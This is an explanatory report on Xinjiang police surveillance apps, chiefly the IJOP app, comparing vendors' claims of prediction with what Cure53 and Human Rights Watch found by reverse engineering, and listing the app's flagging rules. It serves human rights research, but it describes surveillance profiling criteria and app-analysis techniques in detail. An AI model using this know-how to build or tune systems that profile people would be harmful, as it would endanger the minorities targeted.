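# State surveillance apps taken apart: claimed and actual capability

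## What state surveillance apps are and what was claimed for them

State surveillance apps are phone programs through which a government collects information about people, searches their phones, or sends officers to question them. Some run on police phones and others on the phones of the people being watched. Most of what outsiders know about these apps comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where the authorities detained vast numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the late 2010s. Researchers obtained several apps that the Xinjiang police used, and journalists obtained a leaked police database behind some of them.

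The makers of these systems promised prediction. In March 2016, Oster's *China Tries Its Hand at Pre-Crime* reported that the Communist Party had directed China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, to write software that would combine data on citizens' jobs, hobbies and spending, flag unusual behaviour and predict terrorist acts. A CETC subsidiary later supplied the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the Xinjiang police system that gathers data on residents and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Investigators took apart the phone app that officers use with IJOP, and Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that it consisted largely of forms, drop-down menus and task lists. Much of the system appeared to run on simple if-then rules, such as one to investigate the driver of a car if the driver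 is not its registered owner.

The comparison is inexact because CETC's promise concerned a whole system, and the app is only one part of it. Human Rights Watch had no password for the central computers and called them "largely a black box". Either the system is about as simple as its app, or its more sophisticated parts are on the computers the investigators could not examine.

### The campaign in Xinjiang

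About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. In May 2014, after a mass stabbing at a railway station and an attack on a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, the Chinese government began its Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism. Repression grew much heavier from late 2016 under a new regional party secretary, Chen Quanguo, who had come from Tibet. By 2019, credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million. Human Rights Watch later cited an estimate that half a million people were still in prison in September 2022. That year, the UN human rights office found that the abuses might amount to crimes against humanity.

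The government's stated targets are terrorism, separatism and extremism. Chinese law defines extremism so loosely that it can include an "abnormal" beard or a baby's name, and Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the IJOP app treats as suspicious is lawful. The app's criteria are mostly neutral as to religion and ethnicity, and the system collects data on everyone in the region, but the detentions fell on Turkic Muslims. The leaked Urumqi police database described in The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021) may help explain how this happened. It has a marker for looking up Uyghurs, which groups them with terrorists and ex-convicts, but none for Han Chinese, the country's majority. The Xinjiang government denies the whole account, and told the Associated Press in 2025 that there was "absolutely no such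 thing" as large-scale human rights violations there.

### Apps, and the platforms behind them

A phone app of this kind usually has two parts. The client is the program on the phone, which shows screens, collects what the user types or what the phone contains, and sends it to the server. The server is the set of central computers and databases that receive and store this material and send something back. For example, an officer who opens the IJOP app may find a name with a reason beside it. Anyone with a copy of the client can read every possible reason and every field in the form the officer must then fill in, but they can't see how the server picked the name, because the client only displays the result.

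Officers in Xinjiang use several surveillance apps. The IJOP app's main functions are collecting personal data, filing reports and assigning investigations. Human Rights Watch identified two more apps, one for home visits and one for registering migrant workers. According to local government reports, both send data to the IJOP. Police in Urumqi also had a facial recognition app on their phones.

Other apps are installed on residents' phones. Police in Urumqi forced people to install Jingwang Weishi, which searches the phone for listed files and reports any it finds. Residents use Baixing Anquan, or "public safety app", to inform on one another, and the police use it too.

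Police inspecting travellers at border crossings installed an app called Fengcai on their phones. It does much the same job as Jingwang Weishi, but on people who may stay in Xinjiang for only a week. At checkpoints inside the region, officers often plugged the phone into a device instead of using an app. The device, which they called an "anti-terrorism sword", copied contacts and messages and checked files against a list of prohibited items.

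The leaked database belongs to iTap, a platform that the Chinese company Landasoft built for the Urumqi police. About a dozen apps appear to exchange data with iTap, and Human Rights Watch showed that Jingwang Weishi and Fengcai are among them. How iTap relates to the IJOP is unsettled. The procurement notices that Human Rights Watch used name the CETC subsidiary as the IJOP's supplier. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation that drew on leaked Landasoft emails, reports that Landasoft's software powered the IJOP. These accounts could both be true, since a large system can have several contractors. A claim by one firm and a finding about another firm's app may therefore concern different software.

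Similar platforms exist outside Xinjiang. The German broadcaster DW reported that a journalist had accidentally found a demonstration version of a tracking system for the police of Zhangjiakou, a city in Hebei province. Systems of this type are built around "holographic profiles" of individuals.

### Rules, models, fingerprints and errors

A system flags a person, phone or vehicle to mark it as needing attention. Systems produce flags in quite different ways, and "AI" in a brochure can refer to any of them.

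In rule-based flagging, somebody writes down a condition in advance. Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP app, for example, alerts an officer when the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner. Anyone who can read the code can tell exactly whom this rule will catch, including every wife who fills up a car registered to her husband. To build a learned model instead, engineers might take 100,000 past petrol sales, each labelled by whether police later detained the buyer, and have a program adjust its internal numbers until its output fits those labels. Given a new sale, the model returns a score, say 0.83, computed from inputs such as the hour, the distance from home and the quantity of fuel. Nobody wrote a condition for whom to flag, and reading the code would not reveal whom the model will flag. The model also reproduces patterns in its labels, so if police detained people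 for praying, it will get good at finding people who pray.

Simple rules and learned models look the same on the officer's phone, because both produce an alert with a name. An app full of simple alerts is therefore decent evidence of simple rules, but not proof. Real systems also mix the two methods. The IJOP app includes a learned component, a commercial face recogniser from the Chinese company Face++, which checks whether a person matches the photo on an identity card.

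The apps that search phones use a third technique, which compares hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. These apps use a method called MD5, which turns a file of any size into a string of 32 characters. Identical files always give the same string, and changing a single second of a recording gives a completely different one. The app computes the hash of each file on the phone and compares it with the hashes on the police's list. A match shows that this exact file is on the phone, but not whether the owner ever opened it. The app does not judge what the file means and relies on the judgement of whoever put it on the list.

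A false positive is a flag on someone who lacks the property the system claims to detect, so the number of false positives depends on which property that is. If police find a listed recording of the Quran on a phone, the hash match is correct, but it is a false positive as a detection of terrorism.

Rare crimes make the problem much worse. Suppose that 1,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning an attack, and that a system caught 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everybody else. It would flag 990 planners and about 130,000 people who had planned nothing, or some 130 innocent people for every guilty one. No real system is known to come near that accuracy. *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) gives a far worse ratio in its title. Learned models also have too few examples to learn from. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, an American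 think tank, told Oster in 2016 that there are too few terrorist acts to show a program what one looks like in data, and that more records of ordinary life do not help. Lokman Tsui, a communications scholar in Hong Kong, thought that China had the best chance of anyone because its engineers have so much data to experiment on. But more data about people does not make up for the shortage of attacks that Harper described.

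The last term is the threat model, an explicit account of what an adversary can do, to whom, and what resources that takes. Security engineers write these down. A Uyghur in Urumqi deciding whether to call a cousin in Turkey also has one, probably unwritten, and it can include a vendor's boast as if it were fact.

### Who claimed what, and when

Wu Manqing, CETC's chief engineer, made the best-documented claim. Wu told reporters that it was important to examine the cause of a terrorist act afterwards, "but what is more important is to predict the upcoming activities". Wu said the software would build profiles of suspects from bank accounts, jobs, hobbies, consumption and camera footage. Wu said it would flag, for example, a resident of a poor village who suddenly has a lot of money in the bank, or a person with no relatives overseas who often calls foreigners. In October 2014, CETC had won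 the job of developing the software. Human Rights Watch dates CETC's announcement to a press conference in March 2016, but it cites Oster's article, which appeared that month and places Wu's remarks at a conference the previous December.

Both examples are if-then rules, in which someone thought of a suspicious circumstance and proposed to look for it. Wu may have been simplifying for journalists, and CETC may have had something more statistical in mind. Still, the claim is closer to the later finding than the word "predict" suggests.

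Companies were making such claims before CETC's contract. Kang reports that in August 2009, weeks after deadly riots in Urumqi, IBM put out a pamphlet promising Chinese officials that its technology would "prevent problems before they happen". Landasoft began as a reseller of IBM's i2, a program for analysing police intelligence, and then built its own product, which a project manager described in an email as "developed based on i2". By April 2015 Landasoft was promoting its products at a closed exhibition in Xinjiang as a way to detain extremists before they caused trouble. Human Rights Watch reports, without giving a date, that its chief executive said the company wanted to be the "Chinese version of Palantir", the American firm that sells data analysis to police and intelligence agencies. That was an ambition, not a claim about what the product could do. Landasoft was also not the only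 company compared to Palantir. According to ChinAI's *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?*, the newsletter had in 2018 profiled MiningLamp, another company with police customers, which was known as "China's Palantir".

Officials' claims of accuracy are harder to trace. Human Rights Watch quotes the Chinese authorities as saying that their "sophisticated" systems target terrorists "with precision", but does not attribute the words to a particular official. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government who now lives in Germany, told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and that the IJOP's lists were "absolutely correct". Abliz thinks this claim was false. His account is one man's memory of events several years earlier, but it fits with what other former officials told the Associated Press about how fearfully people obeyed the lists.

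On 17 August 2017, Chen Quanguo issued a directive ordering subordinates to maintain round-the-clock surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled". The directive shows what Chen wanted, which may differ from what existed. In February 2018, a village party secretary in Tekes County demonstrated the IJOP to a superior by picking a household and a vehicle at random and having a technician call up their locations. The demonstration showed a search tool that apparently worked well.

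The term "predictive policing" is still in use. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study of government purchasing in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for the American research group C4ADS, lists "predictive policing platforms" among the parts of China's surveillance apparatus and finds that police bureaus are buying biometric equipment that uses AI. Purchasing records are good evidence of what the police ordered, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

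### Four claims to test

The description "an intelligent system that predicts terrorism" is too vague to check as a whole. It combines four claims, each of which could be true without the others.

One claim is that the system collects everything. Researchers can test part of this by examining the app, because each field in a form is something officers must ask about. The IJOP app has fields for details as small as the colour of a person's car. The presence of a field doesn't mean the data is on file, though. The Intercept found code in the Urumqi database that refers to Facebook data and recordings of phone calls, but the leaked copy lacked much of the material the code refers to.

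Another claim is that the system links the data it collects, which is what Wu meant by a "united information environment". The IJOP ties its data to each person's national identity number, so the claim looks sound within Xinjiang. There is reason to doubt that the links extend beyond the region. When the system loses track of someone's phone, the officer sent to find out why can choose "has left Xinjiang" from a menu. Human Rights Watch reasoned that if the IJOP exchanged data with its counterparts elsewhere in China, it would already have had this information. This is a small clue, though, and the menu could include the same option if the systems were connected but slow to share data.

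Another claim is that the system predicts in the strict sense, picking out people who are going to do something they have not yet done. Testing this would require comparing the flags with what the flagged people later did. Outsiders don't have the records to do this, and the police may not have them either, because once officers detain someone over a flag, nobody can learn what that person would have done or whether the flag was right.

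The remaining claim is that the system acts on its own. Kang writes that the IJOP had the authority to trigger arrests, and former officers describe carrying out its orders without question. But in the same article, administrators question the people on the lists, work out risk scores and decide whom to detain. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom officials put in charge of watching the residents of one apartment building, remembers seeing the software in use at a district office in 2017. A young official just out of university clicked a button labelled "Push Alert", and the screen filled with names.

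## How researchers take a surveillance app apart

An Android app is installed from a single file, the APK, which contains the program's code, its menus and much of the text it displays. Reverse engineering means working out what the program does from this file, without the makers' help. Researchers do this in two ways. In static analysis, they recover the code and read it without running it. In dynamic analysis, they run the app and record what it does and what it sends. Static analysis covers the whole program, including functions that a test run would never reach. Dynamic analysis shows the app's real behaviour, but a police app may contact police servers as soon as it starts, which could expose the researchers.

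The IJOP app is the best-documented case. Human Rights Watch investigated it from January 2018 to February 2019, and late in 2018 it brought in Cure53, a security company in Berlin. The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet privacy and is partly funded by the US government, paid for the audit. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) describes ten days of work, not counting preparation and writing up. Human Rights Watch asked questions in a shared chat channel, and the analysts answered them from the code. The investigation was passive, meaning nobody logged in to the app or requested data from the IJOP's servers.

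### Getting a readable copy

In Human Rights Watch's interview *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), senior China researcher Maya Wang said the app was publicly available when the organisation was looking for information about the IJOP, so it downloaded a copy.

A file that anyone can download could be a fake, so the next step was to check who had made it. Android only installs an app if its developer has signed it with a secret key, and the installer includes a matching certificate. Developers write the name on their own certificates, so the name proves little, but only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature. Two apps with the same certificate therefore come from the same holder. The name on the IJOP app's certificate was Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC), which CETC owned outright until 2017. Human Rights Watch found another app that HBFEC had officially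 released on a Chinese government website, and the signatures matched, which showed that HBFEC had built the IJOP app. Separate evidence that the police used it came from official media reports about officers using an IJOP app and from a person familiar with the app who recognised the screenshots.

The analysts then decompiled the app. Developers write Android apps in a language such as Java, and a compiler turns this code into compact instructions for the phone. A decompiler turns those instructions back into something like the original code. The instructions keep the names of classes and functions unless the developer scrambles them, and HBFEC had left them readable. One screen, for example, is named "OverduePersonAddFeedActivity". Compiling discards the names of temporary variables, so the decompiler filled in placeholders such as "localObject1".

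All the text in the app was in Chinese. In *Chinese Police & CloudPets*, a conference talk about the audit, Aranguren (2019) says the analysts unpacked the installer, ran its text file through Google Translate and repackaged the app. Changing the file had broken HBFEC's signature, so they signed the new version themselves. Aranguren called the result a "broken-English" version of the app.

### Tables, screens, fields and traffic

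An app like this keeps a small database on the phone, and the code that creates the database spells out every column. In the IJOP app, the table for a person has 48 columns. They include name, phone, height, blood type, political status, passport and "religious atmosphere", and one seems to record a reason for re-education. The app also contains plain lists of text for its drop-down menus, such as a list of messaging and VPN programs. (A VPN hides a user's internet traffic from the network that carries it.)

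A data column shows what the programmers planned to store, but not who enters it. Cure53 found no screen that used the "religious atmosphere" column and thought it very likely that headquarters supplied the contents. Human Rights Watch later reported a second data-collection page that prompts officers for a person's religious and political status. It could read this page in the code but could not display it. So officers probably do fill in the column, and Cure53 missed this in its ten-day search.

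Reading code gives a poor idea of what an officer sees, so the analysts also opened the app's screens. They couldn't get past the login page, but Android treats each screen as a separate "activity", which a developer can allow other programs to open. The team rebuilt the app with every activity set this way, so they could open any screen from a computer with one typed command, without logging in. Screens for entering data appeared complete, with all their boxes and menus. Screens for showing data came up blank or crashed the app, because their content would have come from the server. As a rule of thumb, Cure53 took editable boxes and a submit button to indicate something an officer starts, and fixed fields to indicate something headquarters has sent.

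Aranguren gives another reason for this step, which is that the analysts could not judge how politically serious the information on a screen was. They gave the activists the modified app and a list of commands so that people who knew Xinjiang could go through the screens themselves.

The app also sends more data than its screens show. The analysts searched the decompiled code for each line that adds a named item to an outgoing message. They found 29 items for the form about people who have stayed abroad too long. Some of these do not appear on the form, including the officer's identity and the phone's latitude and longitude, so the app reports on the officer as well as the person under investigation.

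The last step is to watch the network traffic, and the IJOP team had to be most careful here. Aranguren describes routing the app's traffic through Burp, a program that lets an analyst read the messages between an app and its server, and then through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. If the app tried to reach its server, the server's operators would not see the analysts' address. Without a login, though, the team could not watch the server send an officer a real task.

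The address an app contacts can show where its data goes. Aranguren notes that the IJOP app tries to connect to a server on the public internet, while Fengcai, the app for travellers' phones, sends its results to an address that exists only on a local network. The device that receives a traveller's data must therefore be close by.

### How certain the findings are

Cure53 sorted its 24 findings with a scale of its own, taking the European Convention on Human Rights as the standard.

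| Label | What it means | IJOP findings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | The code and the screen clearly indicate a human rights violation | 3 | Form fields for blood type and political views |
| Evident | The code strongly suggests a violation | 1 | Reports on a person's use of encrypted messengers and VPNs |
| Assumed | There are signs of a violation, but the wider context is unknown | 15 | Code that records nearby wireless networks and their locations |
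| Unclear | The analysts could not confirm the initial suspicion | 5 | A search for book titles |

The introduction to Cure53's report counts four proven violations, but only three findings carry that label. The fourth is presumably the one labelled "evident".

The scale combines a technical judgement with a legal one, so its labels are easy to misread. The analysts confirmed in the code that one form has a menu of banks, a box for the account number and space for notes, yet they labelled this finding "assumed". They labelled the monitoring of electricity use "proven", although they were only assuming that a task from headquarters starts each report. They also suggested that the police might justify this monitoring as a search for cannabis growers or cryptocurrency miners. The description under each finding is therefore a better guide to what the app does than the label. Cure53 left the final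 judgement on human rights to others.

### Why the analysts and the Xinjiang specialist needed each other

Human Rights Watch first worked on the app without outside help. Its director of information security extracted the Chinese phrases and sent them to Wang, who saw "religious atmosphere", "package delivery" and "arrest" but could not tell how they were connected. The code analysts could see those connections in the code but did not read Chinese.

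Understanding the app's labels took background knowledge as well as Chinese. One of its 36 "person types" is a follower of "Six Lines". Wang had to ask an informant, who explained that the lines were religious scholars whom the authorities considered a threat. Another type combines the word for "wild" with a Chinese rendering of "Hajj", the pilgrimage to Mecca. Wang knew from interviews and official documents that the state bans any Hajj it has not organised, and so understood the term as "unofficial Hajj".

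The specialists also misread things that were clear from the code. Human Rights Watch asked about a screen with "Tools" in its name because the police were known to look for people with equipment for sharpening blades. Cure53 examined the code behind the screen and found that it records the software on a phone.

The code analysts made at least one mistake. Many parts of the code have "radio" in their names, and Cure53 described one screen as tracking car radios. Human Rights Watch had pointed out that "radio" seemed to stand for a Chinese term meaning "picked", as in a person or car the system has picked out. The screen sends information about the driver's identity, the driver's phone and any contraband, but nothing about a radio. Human Rights Watch's published report has sections on "matched" persons and "matched" vehicles, and what Cure53 called car radios were almost certainly matched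 vehicles.

### Code that misleads

Developers usually build apps partly from ready-made components, each of which brings functions that the app may never use. Static analysis finds these functions along with everything else in the app.

Human Rights Watch found code in the IJOP app for searching the contents of books by ISBN. It suspected that officers were scanning books to check them against a list of banned titles, which would have fitted everything else known about the campaign. Cure53 found nothing else in the program that called this code. The code refers to ZXing, an open-source barcode reader, so it probably came with a scanning component that the developers had added for another purpose.

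Human Rights Watch corrected its report on the IJOP app after mistaking inactive code for a working feature. As first published in May 2019, the report stated that the app used Face++ to check people against their identity-card photos. It also included a denial by Megvii, which owns Face++, of any relationship with the IJOP. Later that month, Megvii wrote again to say it had checked its access logs and found that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code. According to its *Corrections* page, Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code was in the login function and did not work. The corrected report still describes a function that compares faces with identity-card photos, but no longer attributes it to Face++.

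The mistake could have harmed Megvii. BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* reported that the US government was then considering adding the company to a list that would cut it off from American technology. A PDF edition of the Human Rights Watch report still includes recommendations addressed to Face++ and other companies.

Developers also leave test data in their code. The IJOP code contains a sample alert about a suspicious person who has repeatedly appeared in "inappropriate locations" and displays strong religiousness. The person is named Zhang San, the Chinese equivalent of John Doe, and Human Rights Watch presents the text as a mock example. The sample is some evidence of what the developers expected an alert to look like, but it doesn't describe a real suspect.

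Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions from what an app lacks. Human Rights Watch knew that the authorities treated a Uyghur's links to any of 26 "sensitive countries", such as Turkey and Indonesia, as grounds for detention. It expected to find the countries in the app but could not. Cure53 found no such list either, and suggested that the app might refer to the countries by internal codes. The list could also be on the server, which would send the app only the names of the people it flagged. The list's absence from the app is therefore no evidence that the police had stopped using it.

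### A capability and its use: "Study the Great Nation"

The hardest question for static analysis is whether anyone uses a function that is present and would work. It arose in 2019 over "Study the Great Nation", or Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that offers news, quizzes and video chat. The Communist Party's propaganda department developed it with Alibaba, and it had reportedly passed 100 million downloads. *Analysis-Report “Study the Great Nation” 08.-09.2019* (Heiderich, 2019) presents what a Cure53 team found in fifteen days of work for the Open Technology Fund. Because anyone may install the app, the team could run it normally, and they learned from its log files which server received the data.

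The most alarming finding was code that can run any command with superuser privileges. A superuser, or "root", can read and change everything on a phone. Manufacturers block this access, but some owners unlock, or "root", their phones, which usually adds a small program called "su". The app's code relies on su, so it can't run these commands on an ordinary phone. Heiderich found no evidence that the app used this code, and the app never requested root access while the team was running it. The code is in a component whose name suggests that it handles cryptographic keys. Part of it may have an innocent purpose, since security software often checks whether a phone has been rooted, but such a check doesn't require the ability to run any command.

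The team labelled this finding "evident". In a statement, the Open Technology Fund called the code a backdoor "to rooted devices" and said there was no evidence of whether or how anyone was using it. The Next Web's *Chinese communist party’s app is reportedly spying on its 100M users* (2019) opened by reporting "superuser" access to over 100 million Android devices. The code could have given that access only on rooted phones, and most people never root theirs.

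Other findings have the same gap. The app encrypts face images and emails with DES, a method so weak that an attacker can try every possible key in less than a week, though other parts of the app use stronger methods. A government that could intercept the data would be able to decrypt it on a large scale. But the team could not find out where the images and emails went, or tell from the code whether Alibaba chose the weak method itself or was required to use it. Heiderich's conclusion nevertheless calls the choice "arguably intentional". The app also checks the phone for 960 other apps, which is intrusive, but the report concedes that commercial apps often collect as much data and says the difference is that a government is doing it.

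The team's only "proven" finding was that the developers had scrambled the code to make it hard to read. The finding is correct, but many companies do this to stop competitors from copying their work, and scrambling alone doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights. It matters mainly because it kept the team from answering the other questions.

Asking the makers did not help. ABC News' *China's popular education app is a 'surveillance device in your pocket'* reports that China's State Council Information Office told the Washington Post it had asked the people who run the app and that "there is no such thing as you have mentioned". This denied even the data collection that the team had seen in the app's logs. Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of CETC and HBFEC about the IJOP and had received no answer when it published.

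### What a client app can establish

Wang compared reverse engineering the IJOP app to "having obtained a police manual". Like a manual, the app is strong evidence of what officers have to ask, which categories they must choose from and who wrote the instructions. These things are hard for a government to deny because they are fixed in the program. But the app doesn't show how often officers follow the instructions, how many people have ended up in each category or how the server picks the people it sends officers to investigate.

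An analysis of an app covers only the version examined. Human Rights Watch analysed version 2.1.2.7762, published on 20 November 2017. The app had first come out in December 2016 and was changing quickly. Cure53 reproduces a routine that upgrades the phone's database to version 40 and deletes 17 of its tables, including several on missing persons and "problem" families and houses. If the numbering began with the first release, HBFEC had revised the database about 40 times in under a year. The developers may have rebuilt the deleted tables in another form, so the deletions do not show that the police lost interest in these people. Parts of the analysis may have been out of date by the time Human Rights Watch published its report in May 2019, and it is weak evidence about what officers in Xinjiang carry today.

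Newer versions would need new audits, which is why the cost of the work matters.

### Decompiling with AI

Reverse engineering still takes a lot of labour and expertise, according to Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025). Their survey, *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, now covers 48 studies up to July 2026. The studies apply large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to a range of reverse-engineering tasks. One use is to make a decompiler's output easier to read. The models suggest meaningful names, untangle the logic and write code closer to what a programmer would have written.

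Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested the leading methods on 45,000 samples. They warn that a model can produce flawless-looking code that behaves slightly differently from the original program. Conventional decompilers are clumsy, but they are better at preserving what the program does. Models also did much worse when the original language was not C. The team used two downloadable models of modest size for that comparison, so the strongest current systems may do better.

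For an app like the IJOP's, this changes less than one might expect, because most of an Android app consists of Java-style instructions that ordinary decompilers already handle well. Kohli and colleagues left such instructions out of their study. In 2018 the analysts had readable code almost at once, and they found the fields that each form sends with a one-line search. A model could now translate far better than Google Translate did then, and could trace which screen leads to which, which might save days. But it would not have found the informant who could explain "Six Lines", and somebody would still have had to decide whether it was safe to contact the server.

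The savings should be larger for scrambled apps. In "Study the Great Nation", most decompilers failed on many files because of the scrambling. *Decoupling is a Necessity* (2026) introduces ReSource, a system of language models for recovering scrambled code. It is meant to handle techniques such as control-flow flattening, in which a tool breaks a program's loops and branches into fragments and has a central switch jump between them, hiding their original order. If such systems become reliable, a team with fifteen days could use fewer of them to recover the code and more to find out whether anything calls the superuser function.

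But AI also adds a risk particular to human rights work. The names in the IJOP code were evidence because HBFEC's programmers had chosen them. The phrase "immediate arrest" in the code, for example, is the developers' own description of a box. A language model will give an unnamed function a plausible name that looks exactly like one the developers wrote. Investigators who use these tools therefore need to keep the conventional decompiler's output as well, and check any name against it before quoting it as the developers' own.

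## The rules that flag people in the Xinjiang police app

The IJOP app's code lists the reasons an officer may see beside a name, but the conditions that trigger those reasons are on the server, so researchers have to infer the conditions. This is often easy. If the reason is a mismatch between a driver and a car's registered owner, the condition must be that two identity numbers differ. But researchers can't tell from an alert about "abnormal" electricity use how much use counts as normal.

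### What goes in

Officers type in much of the data. On the collection form, they first choose the occasion from a menu: a home visit, a meeting on the street, a stay in a political education camp, registration for travel abroad, or a check on someone who is registered in Xinjiang but lives elsewhere in China. Human Rights Watch found a sixth option, the arrival of foreign nationals, which only users with administrative rights can choose. The form then has boxes for details such as height to the centimetre, blood type and political affiliation.

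The database table behind the form, which Cure53 reproduced, also has columns for education, work, destination abroad, departure date and any change of name. The address column holds text, but the "religious atmosphere" column holds a whole number. The app stores other menu choices as numbers, so whoever fills in this column probably picks a grade from a short list. Neither organisation reports what the numbers mean.

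The system also receives data that officers don't enter. Purchasing documents that Human Rights Watch had studied earlier mention checkpoints, the visitor systems of housing compounds and schools, cameras, some with face recognition or night vision, and "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The app adds evidence of feeds from electricity meters, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. The data on each parcel include X-ray images, photographs from before and after someone opened it, and whether the person named on it was the one who received it.

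Much of this data has no visible use. None of the app's known alerts depends on height or blood type, and there is no category of alert for parcels. Cure53 assumed that the police wanted reference data so they would notice when a new answer contradicted headquarters' records. That fits the alerts, many of which report that two records disagree. The server may also use the data in ways the app doesn't show, or the data may go unused.

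A student whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said an official phoned her mother in Xinjiang and asked how many years she had used her phone number. Her mother answered eleven, and the official accused her of lying and insisted on seven. Frightened, her mother accidentally hung up, and later got a new SIM card with her son's identity card. She was now using a phone registered to somebody else, which the IJOP also flags. Two days later, the authorities detained her and her son.

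### Thirty-six types of person

A second page of the collection form has a menu of 36 "person types". The page appears, for example, when an officer collects data on the street or in a political education camp.

| Kind | Number | Person types |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, including relatives | 5 | Released from a security-related sentence, and family; released after a sentence for the 2009 Urumqi riots, and family; given a light sentence in the Strike Hard Campaign that became community corrections; sent to political education; relative of someone who was sentenced to death, was shot dead or died setting off a bomb |
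| Religion | 6 | Unofficial imam; unofficial Hajj; follower of the "Six Lines"; shares or receives "Wahhabism"; listed by the national security police under those last three headings; collected money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Conduct | 6 | Stopped using a smartphone; avoids the neighbours and seldom uses the front door; uses abnormal amounts of electricity; has too many children; knows welding and how to make explosives; declines government benefits or official activities |
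| Travel and moving | 6 | Returned from abroad; registered to travel abroad; suddenly came home after a long absence; suddenly sold everything and moved; moved out of the area; moved into the area |
| Gaps found at home visits | 4 | No electricity meter number on file; wrong number of people in the household; undeclared passport; unreported "off-grid" period since 1 January 2016 |
| Records that conflict or connect | 8 | Flagged by the IJOP for abnormal electricity use; does not match identity card, phone or car (three types); linked to a case, to someone on the run, to someone abroad or to someone under special watch (four types) |
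| Other | 1 | Other |

A few of the rules clearly relate to violence, such as the one for knowing how to make explosives. More describe people whom the state has already punished or who avoid the state. Police officers can apply "Wahhabism", a term for an ultra-conservative form of Islam, more broadly than a theologian might.

In the original list, types 1 to 25 read like things an official would learn from a conversation, a file or a visit, while types 26 to 35 correspond to alerts that the server sends. The developers seem to have joined two lists, and electricity appears on both. Type 17 is a household that uses an abnormal amount. Type 26 is the same, but Human Rights Watch adds in brackets that the IJOP has flagged it. An officer can therefore mark a household for abnormal electricity use even if the IJOP has not flagged it.

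Officers can also mark people by reporting any person, vehicle, object or event they find suspicious. They do not need an alert to file a report, which has space for a description, a location, photographs and sound recordings.

### What the system raises

The server sends officers what the app calls "investigative missions". Each has an alert with fixed text and usually a form for the officer's reply. In a sample mission in the code, an officer must find out whether a man still lives in Urumqi and look into his family situation. The developers gave the fictional suspect a Uyghur name and the person reporting him a Han Chinese one. This is only test data, but it suggests whom they had in mind when they wrote the criteria for flagging people, which mostly don't mention ethnicity.

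Many missions concern movement. The server alerts officers when someone moves into or out of the area where they are registered to live, or stays abroad "for too long", a period no Chinese law defines. It also sends alerts when it loses track of a phone, an identity card or a vehicle, which the app calls going "off-grid". The reply form for phones has fields named "expression" and "expressionDesc", which Cure53 does not explain. They may be for describing the manner of the person questioned.

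Other missions flag people who use a car, phone or identity card registered to somebody else. Since July 2016, Xinjiang's petrol stations have read number plates and made drivers swipe their identity cards, which is enough to compare each buyer with the car's owner. It is unclear how the system detects mismatched phones, but Human Rights Watch suggests it could use "data doors". These checkpoint gates secretly record the identifying numbers of the phones people carry through them, while cameras or card readers identify the people.

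The "four associations" are links to the clues of a case, people on the run, people abroad, and people under special watch. The data behind this alert, which Cure53 extracted, include the number and duration of contacts, and the number, time and place of shared journeys. The officer's phone only receives the totals, so another computer must do the counting.

A separate set of alerts concerns "problematic" individuals. The form's code, which Human Rights Watch examined, lists twelve set reasons for flagging someone, each about a relative of that person. The relative may have gone missing, moved, or opened a new phone account. Four of the reasons concern relatives who left the country, with cut-offs of three days, thirty days, half a year and a year. The form then gives the officer hints about what to ask, such as why the relative has a new number. Cure53 assumed that a "problem" person was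 someone who had raised several red flags, which would mean that the system adds up evidence, but the code suggests a simpler method.

At checkpoints, the system picks out what the app calls "matched" persons by their identity card, face or phone. Each alert comes with one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. Cure53 found signs that headquarters chooses the instruction, although the officer may be able to change it. In the published code, if the arrest section of the form is visible and the officer has not ticked the box, the app produces a message in Chinese that means roughly "please select the reply: arrested". For off-grid phones, the app sends the reply to the server only if a similar check produces no message. If the arrest form works in the same way, an officer with an arrest order could not send back the form without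 confirming the arrest.

The app's alert looks more like a match against an existing list than a prediction, although purchasing documents describe checkpoints as receiving "predictive warnings" from the IJOP. Alim, whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, passed freely through checkpoints for a week after his release from detention before an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him they updated the list every day. Prediction may have gone into making the list.

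Vehicles can be "matched" too, if they belong to someone on a watch list or are simply second-hand.

### Suspicious software

Officers also record whether a person uses any of 51 network tools, and under what account. They choose the tool from a menu, and the app does not search the person's phone. Most of the tools are foreign messaging programs, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype and Viber, and most of the rest are VPNs.

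Some entries on the list are too common to single anyone out. One is iMessage, which Apple builds into every iPhone. Others are IPSec, L2TP and PPTP, standard methods for making VPN connections that many phones support without any extra app. The entry "Vpn dialogs" shares its name with an Android component that displays the system's messages about VPN connections. If it refers to that component, the phone of someone who had never used a VPN could still contain a listed item. Whoever compiled the list may have added names from searched phones without checking what each one was.

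A crackdown code-named "913", which targets people for the content and software on their phones, has its own shorter list of eight tools. The list includes WhatsApp, "vpn dialogs" again, and Payeco, a Chinese payment service. An alert about a 913 target gives the phone's unique number, data from nearby phone masts that can help locate it, and whether the owner has removed "unlawful software". Human Rights Watch could not tell how the system identifies these targets, but officers may find them by searching phones by hand.

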